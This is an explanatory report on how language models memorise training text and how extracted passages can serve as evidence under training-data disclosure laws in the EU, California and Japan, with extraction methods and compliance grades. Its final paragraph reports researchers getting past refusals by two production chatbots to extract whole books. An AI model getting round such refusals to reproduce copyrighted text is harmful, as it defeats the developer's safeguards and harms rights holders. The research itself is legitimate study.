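# Memorised Text as Evidence for Training-Data Disclosure and Provenance Duties

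## What memorisation and extraction are

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train these models on very large collections of text, such as web pages, books, news articles and computer code. Much of what a model writes appears nowhere in its training text, but sometimes it reproduces a passage exactly or almost exactly, and occasionally the passage is very long. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta released for anyone to download, generated almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* when prompted with the book's opening words.

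Researchers use "memorisation" for a model's encoding of a passage from its training data, and "extraction" for getting that passage out of the model. An author, newspaper or regulator who wants to know what a developer trained a model on can seldom inspect the training data, but can often use the model. Any passage it reproduces is evidence of what the data contained. The strength of that evidence depends on how training affects the model.

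### How a passage gets into the weights

A model stores whatever it retains from training in its weights, a set of numbers (billions of them in modern models) that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are meaningless. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and 50 tokens come to about 37 English words. The model then assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training software compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely.

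The U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3 Generative AI Training* illustrates training with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*. Training raises the probability that "people" comes next after "There are few". It does the same for each later token in the passage, then moves on to other passages.

Generating text uses the same predictions but does not change the weights. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a separate rule picks one, the software adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. If the rule always picks the most probable token, the same prompt produces the same text every time, at least on the same hardware. If the rule picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, the text varies from one run to the next.

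Developers want a model to predict text it has never seen, so they hope its weights will pick up general patterns, but nothing in the training procedure limits the weights to those. Most passages leave only a faint trace that blends with the traces of other text, while some leave one so strong that, at each step, the model gives the true next token a far higher probability than any alternative. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, compare this to a loaded die that lands on three 95% of the time. In their example, Llama 3.1 70B is given the prompt "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" and assigns very high probability to each successive token of the first page of J. K. Rowling's first Harry Potter novel.

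Fluency alone rarely explains why a model reliably produces a particular run of 50 tokens. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so it shrinks very fast with length. Even if every token had a 90% chance, the model would produce a given run of 50 only about once in 200 attempts.

Researchers only partly understand why a model memorises one passage and not another. Memorisation is more likely when a passage is repeated in the training data and when the model is larger, but results vary by book and by model. When Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books on 14 models, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, in whole or in part. No one can find a memorised passage by inspecting the weights, as they could find a file on a disk. Lemley and Cooper stress that this is not a trade secret, since even the developers usually do not know what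 a model has retained, or where. Researchers therefore have to infer memorisation from the text a model generates or the probabilities it assigns to text.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that a model "contains" a novel might mean that the novel was in the training data, that the model has memorised it, that a user can extract it, or that the developer has infringed the author's rights. Proving one of these claims does not always help to prove the others.

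Inclusion, also called membership, means that the text, or a near-duplicate of it, was in the training data. Near-duplicates count because, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, a changed comma makes no real difference to what the model was trained on. Memorisation means that the model's weights encode this specific passage, which shows in an unusually high probability of generating it. Extraction means that somebody prompts the model and the memorised passage appears in its output. Whether the use was lawful depends on the developer's conduct and the applicable law, so no measurement of the model can settle it.

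A model can only memorise text that was in its training data, so memorisation implies inclusion. Extraction, if done properly, shows memorisation and therefore inclusion. The reverse inferences fail, because a model may not memorise a text it was trained on, and a tester may not be able to extract a text the model has memorised.

A book can be in a model's training data without leaving extractable text, as Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* shows. According to the judgment in Kadrey's lawsuit against Meta, the book was in Llama's training data. Lemley and Cooper prompted Llama 3.1 70B with the novel's first few sentences, trying several prompt lengths, and got back a plausible supernatural thriller that was not Kadrey's. The model did name the hero, James Stark, who was not in the prompt, so it had evidently retained something about the book, or about what people had written of it, but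 not its wording. A tester relying only on this experiment would have had no extracted text to use as evidence that the book was in the data.

Extraction can also miss text that the model has memorised. Again using Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues calculated that 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* lies in passages the model is more likely to generate than any comparable passage from a book it was not trained on. Only 12.3% of the book would be reproduced word for word within 100,000 attempts. The least probable memorised passages have about a 1 in 10²¹ chance of appearing on any given attempt, so no practical number of prompts is likely to reveal them.

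An old objection to using extraction as evidence is that the text comes from the prompt. When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, it showed GPT-4 continuing one of the newspaper's articles for hundreds of words with only scattered differences. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts or picked its examples from many attempts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that one could find the same article on a toothpick, given sufficiently precise instructions for measuring it. If the text really came from the prompt, extraction would reveal nothing about the training data.

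Sometimes the user does supply the text that the model outputs. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the clearest example, in which a user types "Repeat after me" and the first sentence of *Harry Potter*, and the chatbot repeats it. That proves only that the chatbot follows instructions. In the *Times* example, however, the prompt contained the beginning of the article and the output contained the rest. In reply to Cowen, *The Files Are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) argues that when the output contains hundreds of specific words that the user did not supply, and no outside source is feeding the model, the words can only come from its weights. I would not need memorisation to explain a continuation of five or ten words, which may just be a common phrase, so a claim of extraction still requires long enough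 passages and a comparison with text the model was not trained on.

Whether training on a text is lawful is a separate question. In Kadrey's case, nobody needed extraction to show that the books were in the training data. The judge still held that training on them was fair use, the American exception for certain unlicensed uses, but stressed how little evidence the plaintiffs had offered of harm to their market. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced. A developer that admits inclusion can therefore still win, though a reproduced passage can contribute to a loss, depending on the court and the facts.

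### What an outsider can reach

The *Da Vinci Code* figures were possible only because Llama is an open-weight model, meaning anybody can download its weights. A tester who has the weights can choose the rule that picks tokens and compute the exact probability of any passage, without waiting for the model to produce it. The downloaded copy also stays the same, so another tester can repeat the work years later.

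A production model is one that a company offers as a service, such as ChatGPT or Claude. For *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sent prompts and received text, without the model's probabilities for it. Companies train their models to refuse some requests and may also filter prompts or outputs, so a refusal is poor evidence that the model has not memorised a passage. The company can also change or withdraw the product. Ahmed and colleagues gave the affected companies 90 days' notice before publishing, and within that time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models they had tested, became unavailable in Anthropic's chat interface.

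Developers can release a model's weights without releasing its training data. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues note that outsiders typically do not know how developers trained even the models they can download. Exceptions such as the research model OLMo 2, whose training corpus is public, are valuable because testers can check whether a text was in the training data.

Production models further complicate testing because they may use retrieval, which means fetching documents while answering rather than relying only on what the weights encode. The Copyright Office describes how Claude can handle a question about the 2024 Emmy awards. The model writes search queries, a search engine runs them, and the system adds the text of the top results to the prompt. If the answer reproduces a paragraph from one of those articles, the paragraph came from the web search and is not evidence about training. Anyone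 testing for memorisation has to switch retrieval off or otherwise rule it out.

### The first extraction, and the problem it exposed

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-2 had memorised some of its training text. For some years, many researchers had assumed that large models hardly memorised anything, because they associated memorisation with overfitting and large models showed little of it. A model overfits when it predicts its training text much better than fresh text. The average prediction error of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, was only about 10% lower on the training text.

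In "Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models" (2021), Carlini et al. generated 200,000 samples from GPT-2 in each of three ways and ranked them by six measures. Most of the measures looked for text that GPT-2 rated as unusually probable compared with a baseline, such as a smaller model or an ordinary file-compression program. The researchers took 1,800 candidates from the top of these rankings, searched for each one online, and confirmed 604 as training text. The confirmed text included news headlines, software licences, and one person's name, address and phone number. Some of the sequences occurred in only one training document.

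Finding a passage online does not prove that OpenAI had collected it, so Carlini and colleagues sent all 1,800 candidate passages to GPT-2's creators, who searched the original dataset for them. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) estimates that their attack verifiably recovered only about 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data, and raises the possibility that earlier attacks extracted much more that nobody could check.

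Most outsiders cannot count on a developer to search its training data for them. Developers hold the training records, and according to the Copyright Office the major ones often keep their datasets for future projects. Rights holders see only the model, and a developer facing their lawsuit has little reason to help. Some laws now require developers to disclose something about their training data, but an outsider who has only the disclosure cannot easily check it. Extraction is one of the few tests an outsider can run without the developer's cooperation.

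When a publisher gets a chatbot to continue a page of one of its novels, the result raises several questions. What did the law require the developer to disclose about that novel, or about the collection it came in? How did the publisher obtain the passage, and could someone else obtain it again? Could a model that was not trained on the novel have produced the same words? What does the passage show about the publisher's other novels, which the chatbot does not reproduce? If the novel was in the training data, did the copy come from a licensed e-book, a pirate library or a fan site that had quoted the chapter, and when and on what terms did the developer get it? If the publisher can answer these questions, which court or regulator could act on the answers?

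## What disclosure rules ask of developers and what has been published

The European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013, the two best-known binding disclosure laws, do not require developers to list the individual works they trained on. A publisher that gets a chatbot to continue a page of its novel will therefore rarely find a public statement about that novel. Usually it will find, at most, a description of the datasets and websites from which the developer took its text. An extracted passage can be used to check that description only if the description is specific enough to be proved wrong.

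### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary about the content used for training". Providers are organisations that put models able to do many different tasks on the EU market, and open-source developers are not exempt. According to Recital 107, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the summary is meant to help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests enforce their rights. The recital also says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and take account of trade secrets. This limit on detail is hard to reconcile with the summary's purpose, because a novelist enforcing a right needs to know about one particular novel.

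The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, published on 24 July 2025, contains the form that every provider must fill in. The form covers all stages of training, from initial training on vast amounts of text to later fine-tuning, but not documents that a finished model retrieves while answering. Providers start with general facts, such as the languages in the data, the kinds of content (fiction, press articles, source code) and the month in which they last collected data. They also tick one of three size bands. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. At 100,000 words a novel, a corpus of about 7,400 novels and a corpus of 74 million would both fall in this band.

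The main part of the form deals with where the data came from, and the required detail varies a good deal by source.

| Source of the data | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one; a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names, if already publicly known; otherwise a general description |
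| Websites the provider scraped | Crawler names, purposes and behaviour; collection period; kinds of site; the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| User data | Whether it comes from conversations with the model or from other services, and which services |
| Synthetic data | Which AI models generated it |
| Anything else, such as scanned books | A description in prose |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the provider used. For a provider that trained on 5 trillion tokens of text from public datasets, the threshold would be 150 billion tokens, or about 1.1 million novels. A collection of 200,000 pirated novels would fall far below it, and the provider could describe the whole collection with a few words about its language and content.

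For websites, the provider lists domain names such as example.com, but not the pages it took from each. A large provider lists the top 10% of domains, so one that had scraped 10 million would list 1 million. That list would very probably include a national newspaper and omit a novelist's own site with two sample chapters. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that providers could not tell whether to calculate the "top 10%" separately for each type of content or for all of it together.

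Providers can also use web text without including its source sites in the domain list. Many developers use Common Crawl, a free, downloadable archive of web pages. The template treats its snapshots as public datasets, so a provider names the snapshot and need not list the sites in it. A site owner can search the snapshot if the developer has identified which one it used.

Licensed data needs the least disclosure, on the reasoning that the rights holders signed the contracts and already know about the use. That does not help an author whose publisher made the deal. The rules on synthetic data cover distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The provider must name the other model if it is on the market. If it is not, the provider may have to describe that model's training data, so that nobody can hide a source by passing it through an unreleased model.

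The Commission states that the template does not require details of specific works. When a domain is missing from the list, the Commission recommends that providers answer in good faith if a rights holder asks whether they scraped and trained on protected material from that domain. For most authors, this answer would be more useful than the list. But answering is voluntary, the Commission sets no deadline, and a provider can ignore the question and still complete the template correctly.

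The summary is due by the day a model goes on the EU market. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why they cannot reasonably retrieve the information. The think tank Open Future warned, in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough*, that a provider might present a new model as an update to an old one to use the later deadline. Anyone who modifies someone else's model must name the original but describe only the data they added. If the original predates August 2025, there may not yet be a summary for most of the training data.

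### The documentation that only authorities can read

The Act also requires a fuller account, which the public does not get. Under Article 53(1)(a), providers must keep technical documentation and give it on request to national authorities or the AI Office. The AI Office is the Commission department that has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Under Annex XI, the documentation must include the type and provenance of the training data, how the provider obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered the data, and the number of data points with their scope and main characteristics. Open-source developers are exempt from this duty unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

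A publisher with a page extracted from a model would want to know its provenance. Annex XI does not require a list of works either, but an official could compare a provider's public summary with its internal account of where the data came from. A publisher has only the summary and whatever text the model will reproduce.

### California's twelve topics

Section 3111 of the California Civil Code, passed as AB 2013, has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers who make a generative AI system available to Californians must post documentation on their websites, including a "high-level summary of the datasets" that covers twelve topics. Several of these topics overlap with the EU template, such as the collection period, the amount of data (which developers may give in ranges) and the use of synthetic data.

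Some of California's other requirements go further than the EU's. A developer must give the sources or owners of its datasets, state whether it bought or licensed them, and give the dates on which it first used them. The law applies to systems released since January 2022, so it already covers many models for which EU summaries are not due until August 2027. It exempts a few narrow categories, such as systems built only for security or for flying aircraft. However, it does not require developers to list domain names or crawler names, and a site owner needs both to work out whether a developer visited the site.

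A developer can cover most of the twelve topics in a sentence each. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, describes OpenAI's document, which groups the data for all the company's systems into public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. OpenAI also states that it began collecting data around 2018. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, complains that this does not tell copyright holders whether OpenAI used their property. That is correct, but the statute probably does not require OpenAI to tell them. The relevant topic is whether the datasets include "any data protected by copyright", and the answer is always yes for a dataset scraped from the open web.

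xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, has sued to block the law. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, contrary to the First Amendment, that the statute is too vague, and that compulsory disclosure of trade secrets amounts to taking its property. On 4 March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement against xAI while the case continues, finding that the company had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. According to Popular AI, one of the appeal judges, Danielle Forrest, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand such information ends. The court had published no decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. Whatever it decides about temporary relief, the constitutional questions will remain open.

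### Japan's questions about particular web pages

Japan's approach is softer but, in one respect, closer to what an author needs. On 25 August 2026 the government adopted a code of principles that is not legally binding (Jiji Press, *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data*, 2026). A business that accepts the code must either follow each principle or publish its reasons for not doing so (Cabinet Office, *Principles-Code for Protection of Intellectual Property Protection and Transparency*, provisional English translation). The code also covers companies abroad that offer their services in Japan.

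Principle 1 calls for a public outline of the model, its training data and its crawlers, along with measures to protect intellectual property, such as keeping training logs for a time and trying not to crawl pirate sites. The outline can contain very little detail. The Cabinet Office's sample disclosures, *Principles-Code for Protection of intellectual property and transparency*, include an entry on web crawling that reads only "Conducted".

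Under Principle 2, somebody who is involved in legal proceedings to protect a creative work, or is preparing them, can send a developer a web address and ask whether the training data includes it. The requester has to explain the grounds for asking, state what the answer is for, and promise not to use it for anything else. The Cabinet Office gives the example of a creator who finds AI output identical or similar to work on their website, and asks whether the developer crawled that domain or got its content from a third party. An extracted passage would be an obvious ground for such a request. The developer's answer could then link the passage to a place where the developer found it, which extraction usually cannot do.

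The code has serious limits. The developer need only check information it can easily access, and it may withhold trade secrets. A footnote limits requesters to asking about addresses they name, so they cannot ask more broadly whether a work is in the data. Someone whose novel reached the developer through a pirate site would therefore have to know which site. The Cabinet Office will publish a list of businesses that have accepted the code, but it will not review what they submit.

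Principle 3 lets users make a similar request if they worry that something they generated resembles existing work. They must provide the output and the prompt, and promise not to use the answer in litigation. The answer could help a company decide whether a generated image is safe to publish, but a rights holder gathering evidence would have to use Principle 2.

### What providers have published under the EU rules

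For months after the EU duty took effect, the largest developers did not use the template. In *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), Open Future reprinted everything it could find on the training data of GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Mistral Large 3. Each description was a short paragraph or less, and OpenAI's was one sentence.

Most of what outsiders know about compliance since then comes from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) breaks the template down into 242 checks. An evaluator scores each one as sufficient (1), partly sufficient (0.5) or insufficient (0), and a second person verifies the result. The scores are averaged, with more weight given to important items, to produce two letter grades from A+ to F. The transparency grade reflects how clear, complete, consistent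 and correct the information is, and the usefulness grade reflects how easily people can find the document and understand it well enough to act on it.

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026), Blankvoort and colleagues reported that in January 2026 they could find only four training-data summaries, plus a Microsoft document for the model Phi-4 that resembled one. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements, and Mistral did not reply. That excuse looked weak because the publicly minded Swiss AI Initiative had published a summary for its Apertus models that scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. Where the template asks about public data, Microsoft had written that it "follows all relevant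 laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues argued that if small open-source teams could produce a proper summary, well-funded companies could too.

Many more summaries appeared as enforcement approached. On 7 August 2026 the Lab reported, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, that it had found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. The average grade was around C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. Some summaries were hard to find even for people looking for them. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act, away from its model documentation.

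The most important finding was that no provider had named the specific sites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers said they used Common Crawl but did not say which version, so a site owner could not tell which snapshot to search. Some, including Mistral, did not name their crawlers. The Lab noted that Reddit had sued Anthropic in 2025 for allegedly scraping its users' comments, and that Anthropic's summary contained no information about scraped domains.

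These omissions make a provider's summary very hard to contradict with extracted text. If a provider lists its domains and leaves out a newspaper, a long extracted passage from that newspaper is at least a reason to ask how the text got into the training data. But a provider that says only that it used publicly available web text has not denied using the newspaper, so the passage doesn't contradict its summary.

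By early December the Lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had grown to 80 summaries, 64 of them graded. Chinese developers, almost absent in August, now included ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek as well as MiniMax. The large American companies still had lower grades than the small open projects. All six graded OpenAI summaries, including the one for GPT-6 Astra, got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's eight got C or C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness. Google did slightly better, with C+ for transparency and C for usefulness for both Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4. One summary from the French company Pleias got A+ on both measures.

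The Lab also listed 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could find none. They include 14 Google models, OpenAI's Sora 2 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The count is preliminary, and some entries are debatable because one summary may cover several models with the same training content, and a model derived from another may need only an account of the additional data. For example, OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lab acknowledges that this could be lawful if Luna is the base model for Sol and the two differ little, but thinks that models this capable should have their own summaries.

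The grades also do not show whether a provider complied with the law. The method treats the template's optional fields as compulsory, in order to reward providers who volunteer more, so a provider could meet its legal duty and still lose marks. Providers with less to disclose can also score well more easily. Bria, an image-model company that trained only on licensed material, got 95% for usefulness in the January assessment, and the template requires very little information about licensed material. Most importantly, the evaluators compare each summary with the template, not with the training data, so a clear and apparently complete summary that left out an embarrassing dataset could still get an A.

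### Would fuller summaries give away trade secrets?

Developers' main argument against more detail is that their choice of data is a trade secret. In its California case, xAI says that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect for their own models. The state replies that it asks only for high-level descriptions, and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

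Open Future doubts that there is much to protect. It argues that the major developers all train their core models on more or less the same material, because they all take everything publicly available that they can get. Properly completed lists of the top 10% of domains would then be nearly identical, and rivals would learn nothing from them. This is plausible for most of the open web, but nobody could test it in August, when the Lab had found no provider that named its sites. The argument is less convincing for unusual private collections, or for the way a developer filters and mixes its data, which may well give it an advantage. The template already protects most of that, since it does not require the exact mix and lets providers leave private datasets unnamed unless their names are already public.

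The trade-secret argument is therefore weakest for scraped websites, the subject on which the summaries contain the least information. Orr points out that copyright lawsuits have also given developers an incentive to be opaque, and a list of scraped domains would show thousands of potential plaintiffs where to start. That incentive would help explain why Bria, which had only licensed data to describe, found the form so much easier to fill in.

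## How training text is extracted and measured

If no summary of a model's training data mentions a publisher's novel, the publisher has to test the model. The usual test uses a passage of 100 tokens, or about 75 words. The tester gives the model the first 50 tokens (the prefix) as a prompt and holds back the other 50 (the suffix). If the model produces the suffix, it has probably memorised it. Researchers seldom use a much shorter suffix, because a capable model can sometimes guess one.

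In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues divide any extraction procedure into five parts: the model, the rule for picking tokens, the prompts, the score, and the test for whether that score counts as memorisation. Changing any of them can change the result, so a claim that a model reproduced 4% or 96% of a novel means little without these details.

### The probability of a passage

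A tester who has the model's weights feeds in the whole passage, prefix and suffix together, and reads off the probability that the model gave to each true token of the suffix, given everything before it. Multiplying these 50 numbers gives the generation probability of the suffix:

P(suffix | prefix) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first suffix token given the prefix, p₂ is the probability of the second given the prefix and the first suffix token, and so on. The calculation takes a single pass through the model.

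The same number shows how many attempts a user would need to see the suffix. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing the suffix at least once in n attempts is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) proposed this way of measuring extraction in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. They also checked the formula by generating 1,000 outputs from Pythia 6.9B, an open research model, for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The passages appeared about as often as the formula predicted.

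If every true token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token suffix has a probability of 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and a tester needs about 580 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. Small changes in the probability per token make an enormous difference:

| Probability of each token | Probability of the 50-token suffix | Attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 61% | 4 |
| 0.95 | 8% | 38 |
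| 0.9 | 0.5% | 580 |
| 0.8 | 0.001% | 210,000 |
| 0.5 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | over 3,000,000,000,000,000 |

A model that gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.5 is predicting the text very well. But a tester sending a thousand prompts a second would need more than 100,000 years to be confident of getting the whole passage as output.

Length matters just as much. At a probability of 0.9 per token, a suffix of 100 tokens would take about 110,000 attempts instead of 580. Researchers therefore usually extract long texts in short instalments.

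### Greedy and probabilistic extraction

Most earlier research used a simpler test called greedy extraction, as do many of the reports that developers publish with new models. The software always picks the most probable next token, and the tester counts the passage as extracted only if all 50 tokens match. This takes one attempt and gives a yes or no, but it fails if the true token is only the second most probable at even one point.

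Hayes and colleagues give an example from Pythia 12B. The model's first choice was correct for 36 tokens in a row, but the true 37th token was its second choice. Greedy decoding therefore took the wrong token, and the rest of the output diverged from the original. With the correct 37th token, every remaining token would have been the model's first choice. When the researchers instead sampled each token from the 40 most probable, in proportion to their probabilities, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing the whole suffix on each attempt. Seventeen attempts would give a 95% chance of producing it at least once, but the greedy test counts this passage as not extracted.

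Probabilistic extraction counts a passage as extracted if its generation probability reaches a chosen threshold. This can give much higher extraction rates than greedy decoding. Hayes and colleagues tested 10,000 passages from the Enron company emails in Pythia's training data. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of them from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With random sampling and no limit on attempts, the figures rose to 9.04% and 16.07%.

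Greedy extraction can also misidentify which of two models has memorised more. In the same experiments, Pythia 1B had a higher greedy rate than GPT-Neo 1.3B, which is similar in size and was also trained on the Enron emails. The order reversed under random sampling, whatever the number of attempts. A regulator who compared developers' published greedy rates could easily rank their models wrongly.

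The greedy rate may, though, overstate how much memorised text a user would see in only a few attempts. With Pythia 2.8B, it took more than 17 attempts per passage before the share of passages with an even chance of appearing matched the greedy rate. An author who wants evidence that their text was in the training data can make hundreds of attempts, but a court asking how often ordinary users see that text would care more about the first few.

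### Allowing for small differences

An exact-match test can miss obvious copying. If a model reproduces a page of a novel but writes "Mom" where the British edition has "Mum", the page fails the test. Testers therefore often accept near-verbatim matches, which they usually define by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) allows up to five token edits in a 50-token suffix.

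For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact suffix. Its greedy output was slightly different, so the passage would have failed an exact greedy test. The probability of producing the suffix or a version within five edits of it was at least 71.6%.

A 50-token suffix has more than a trillion variants with two or fewer replacements, too many to score individually. A tester could generate outputs and count the close ones, but a reliable estimate near a threshold of 0.1% would require about 100,000 outputs per passage. Cooper and colleagues instead use beam search, which extends several partial continuations at once and repeatedly discards the least probable. They keep 20, then add up the probabilities of the finished continuations that fall within five edits of the original. The result is a minimum because the search can miss some versions. The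 method takes only about as much computation as generating 20 outputs, but it requires the model's weights.

The researchers tried all four combinations of these methods on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B:

| | Exact match | Up to five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probabilistic | 1.42% | 2.57% |

For the same model and passages, measured extraction is four times as high under the loosest measure as under the strictest. The extra matches are unlikely to be coincidences, because the rates stayed near zero on Wikipedia passages written after OLMo 2's training data ended.

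Many of the additional matches differ from the original in trivial ways. For Llama 2 70B and *The Great Gatsby*, the researchers found 1,606 overlapping passages that failed the exact probabilistic test but passed the near-verbatim one. In 1,289 of these, the model could never have produced the exact suffix under the researchers' sampling rule. One typical difference was an extra space after a dash. I think a 50-token match that differs only by a space should still count as evidence that the text was in the training data.

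### Coverage of a whole book

Testing a few passages may miss the parts of a novel that a model has memorised, so Cooper and colleagues tested each book in their 2025 study from beginning to end. Their software took the first 100 tokens, computed the probability of the suffix, moved forward ten characters and repeated this. This produced about 27,000 passages from *The Great Gatsby*. They made the passages overlap because outsiders do not know where the developer's software cut the book into pieces for training.

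The researchers then computed coverage, the share of the book's characters that fall within at least one extracted suffix:

coverage = characters in at least one suffix with probability at or above the threshold ÷ all characters in the book

The usual threshold is a 0.1% chance that the model generates the suffix. A suffix at that threshold has an average token probability of about 87%, and a tester would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

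All 200 books in the study came from Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 books that circulated through file-sharing networks and that several developers are known to have used. The researchers picked 100 of the study's books at random and chose the other 100 by hand, including popular books, obscure ones and works by the authors who had sued Meta.

For Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* had coverage of about 96.3% at the usual threshold. The following figures use higher thresholds and compare it with two other models that had Books3 in their training data:

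| Model | Coverage at 1% or more | At 10% or more | At 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

According to the last column, Llama 3.1 70B would produce the exact suffix at least half the time, on average, for over two-fifths of the book. A tester would have extracted almost nothing from Pythia 12B, a smaller model whose training data included the same collection.

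*Harry Potter* is exceptional. For both Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B, most of the 200 books had coverage below 2%, but many had coverage above 10%. Results also varied between models of similar size from different companies. Coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was 49.1% for Llama 3.1 70B, 5.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 3.9% for DeepSeek V1 67B.

Averages across a whole collection hide these differences. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised only about 0.6% of randomly chosen Books3 passages, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. The average is irrelevant to Orwell's estate, though a developer could present it as proof that memorisation is rare.

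Longer prompts can also extract more text. For Llama 3.1 70B, coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* rose from about 12.5% with 50-token prefixes from the book to nearly 80% with 800-token prefixes. For a novel published after Llama's training data ended, coverage stayed at zero at every prefix length, apart from the copyright notice.

Even very high coverage does not show that a user could get the whole book from the model in a single run, because the tester supplies a piece of the real text before every suffix and so must already have the book. Cooper and colleagues therefore needed a separate experiment to produce their nearly complete copy of *Harry Potter*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the words "Mr. and Mrs. D" and used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time, with the model's earlier output as the prompt. After those opening words, the only text their program added was the next chapter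 heading, when the model would otherwise have stopped at the end of a chapter.

The output's similarity to the 304-page original was 0.992, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the differences were in spacing, capitals and the marking of italics. Beam search involves no random choices, so the result is repeatable.

### What a tester can do without the weights

Without the weights, a tester can usually only estimate the probability of a suffix by counting how often it appears in the model's output, which works badly for rare passages. If a suffix does not appear in 1,000 attempts, the tester can be fairly confident, by the query-budget formula, that its probability is below 0.3%. But Cooper and colleagues would have counted it as extracted from an open-weight model at a probability of only 0.1%.

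Checking a whole novel by sampling would be impractical. To have a 95% chance of catching each suffix at the 0.1% threshold, a tester would need about 3,000 outputs for each of the 27,000 passages in *The Great Gatsby*, or 81 million in all. With the model's weights, the check takes 27,000 passes, one for each passage. The developer of a production model has its weights and could run this check for any book without disclosing them.

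The standard test also works poorly on chatbots. A model that has had only its initial training tends to continue whatever text it receives, but a chatbot has been trained further to answer its user. Given half a paragraph, it may comment on the paragraph instead of finishing it. The tester usually cannot use beam search or control exactly how the service picks tokens, either.

### Extracting books from production models

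Ahmed and colleagues therefore used a different procedure for four production models. They gave each model the opening of a book, usually a sentence or two with the final words removed, and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the answer contained most of the missing words, they kept asking the model to continue, without supplying more of the book. They stopped when the model refused or output text marking the end of the book, or when they reached a fixed limit on requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied from the start, but the researchers had to get past refusals by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

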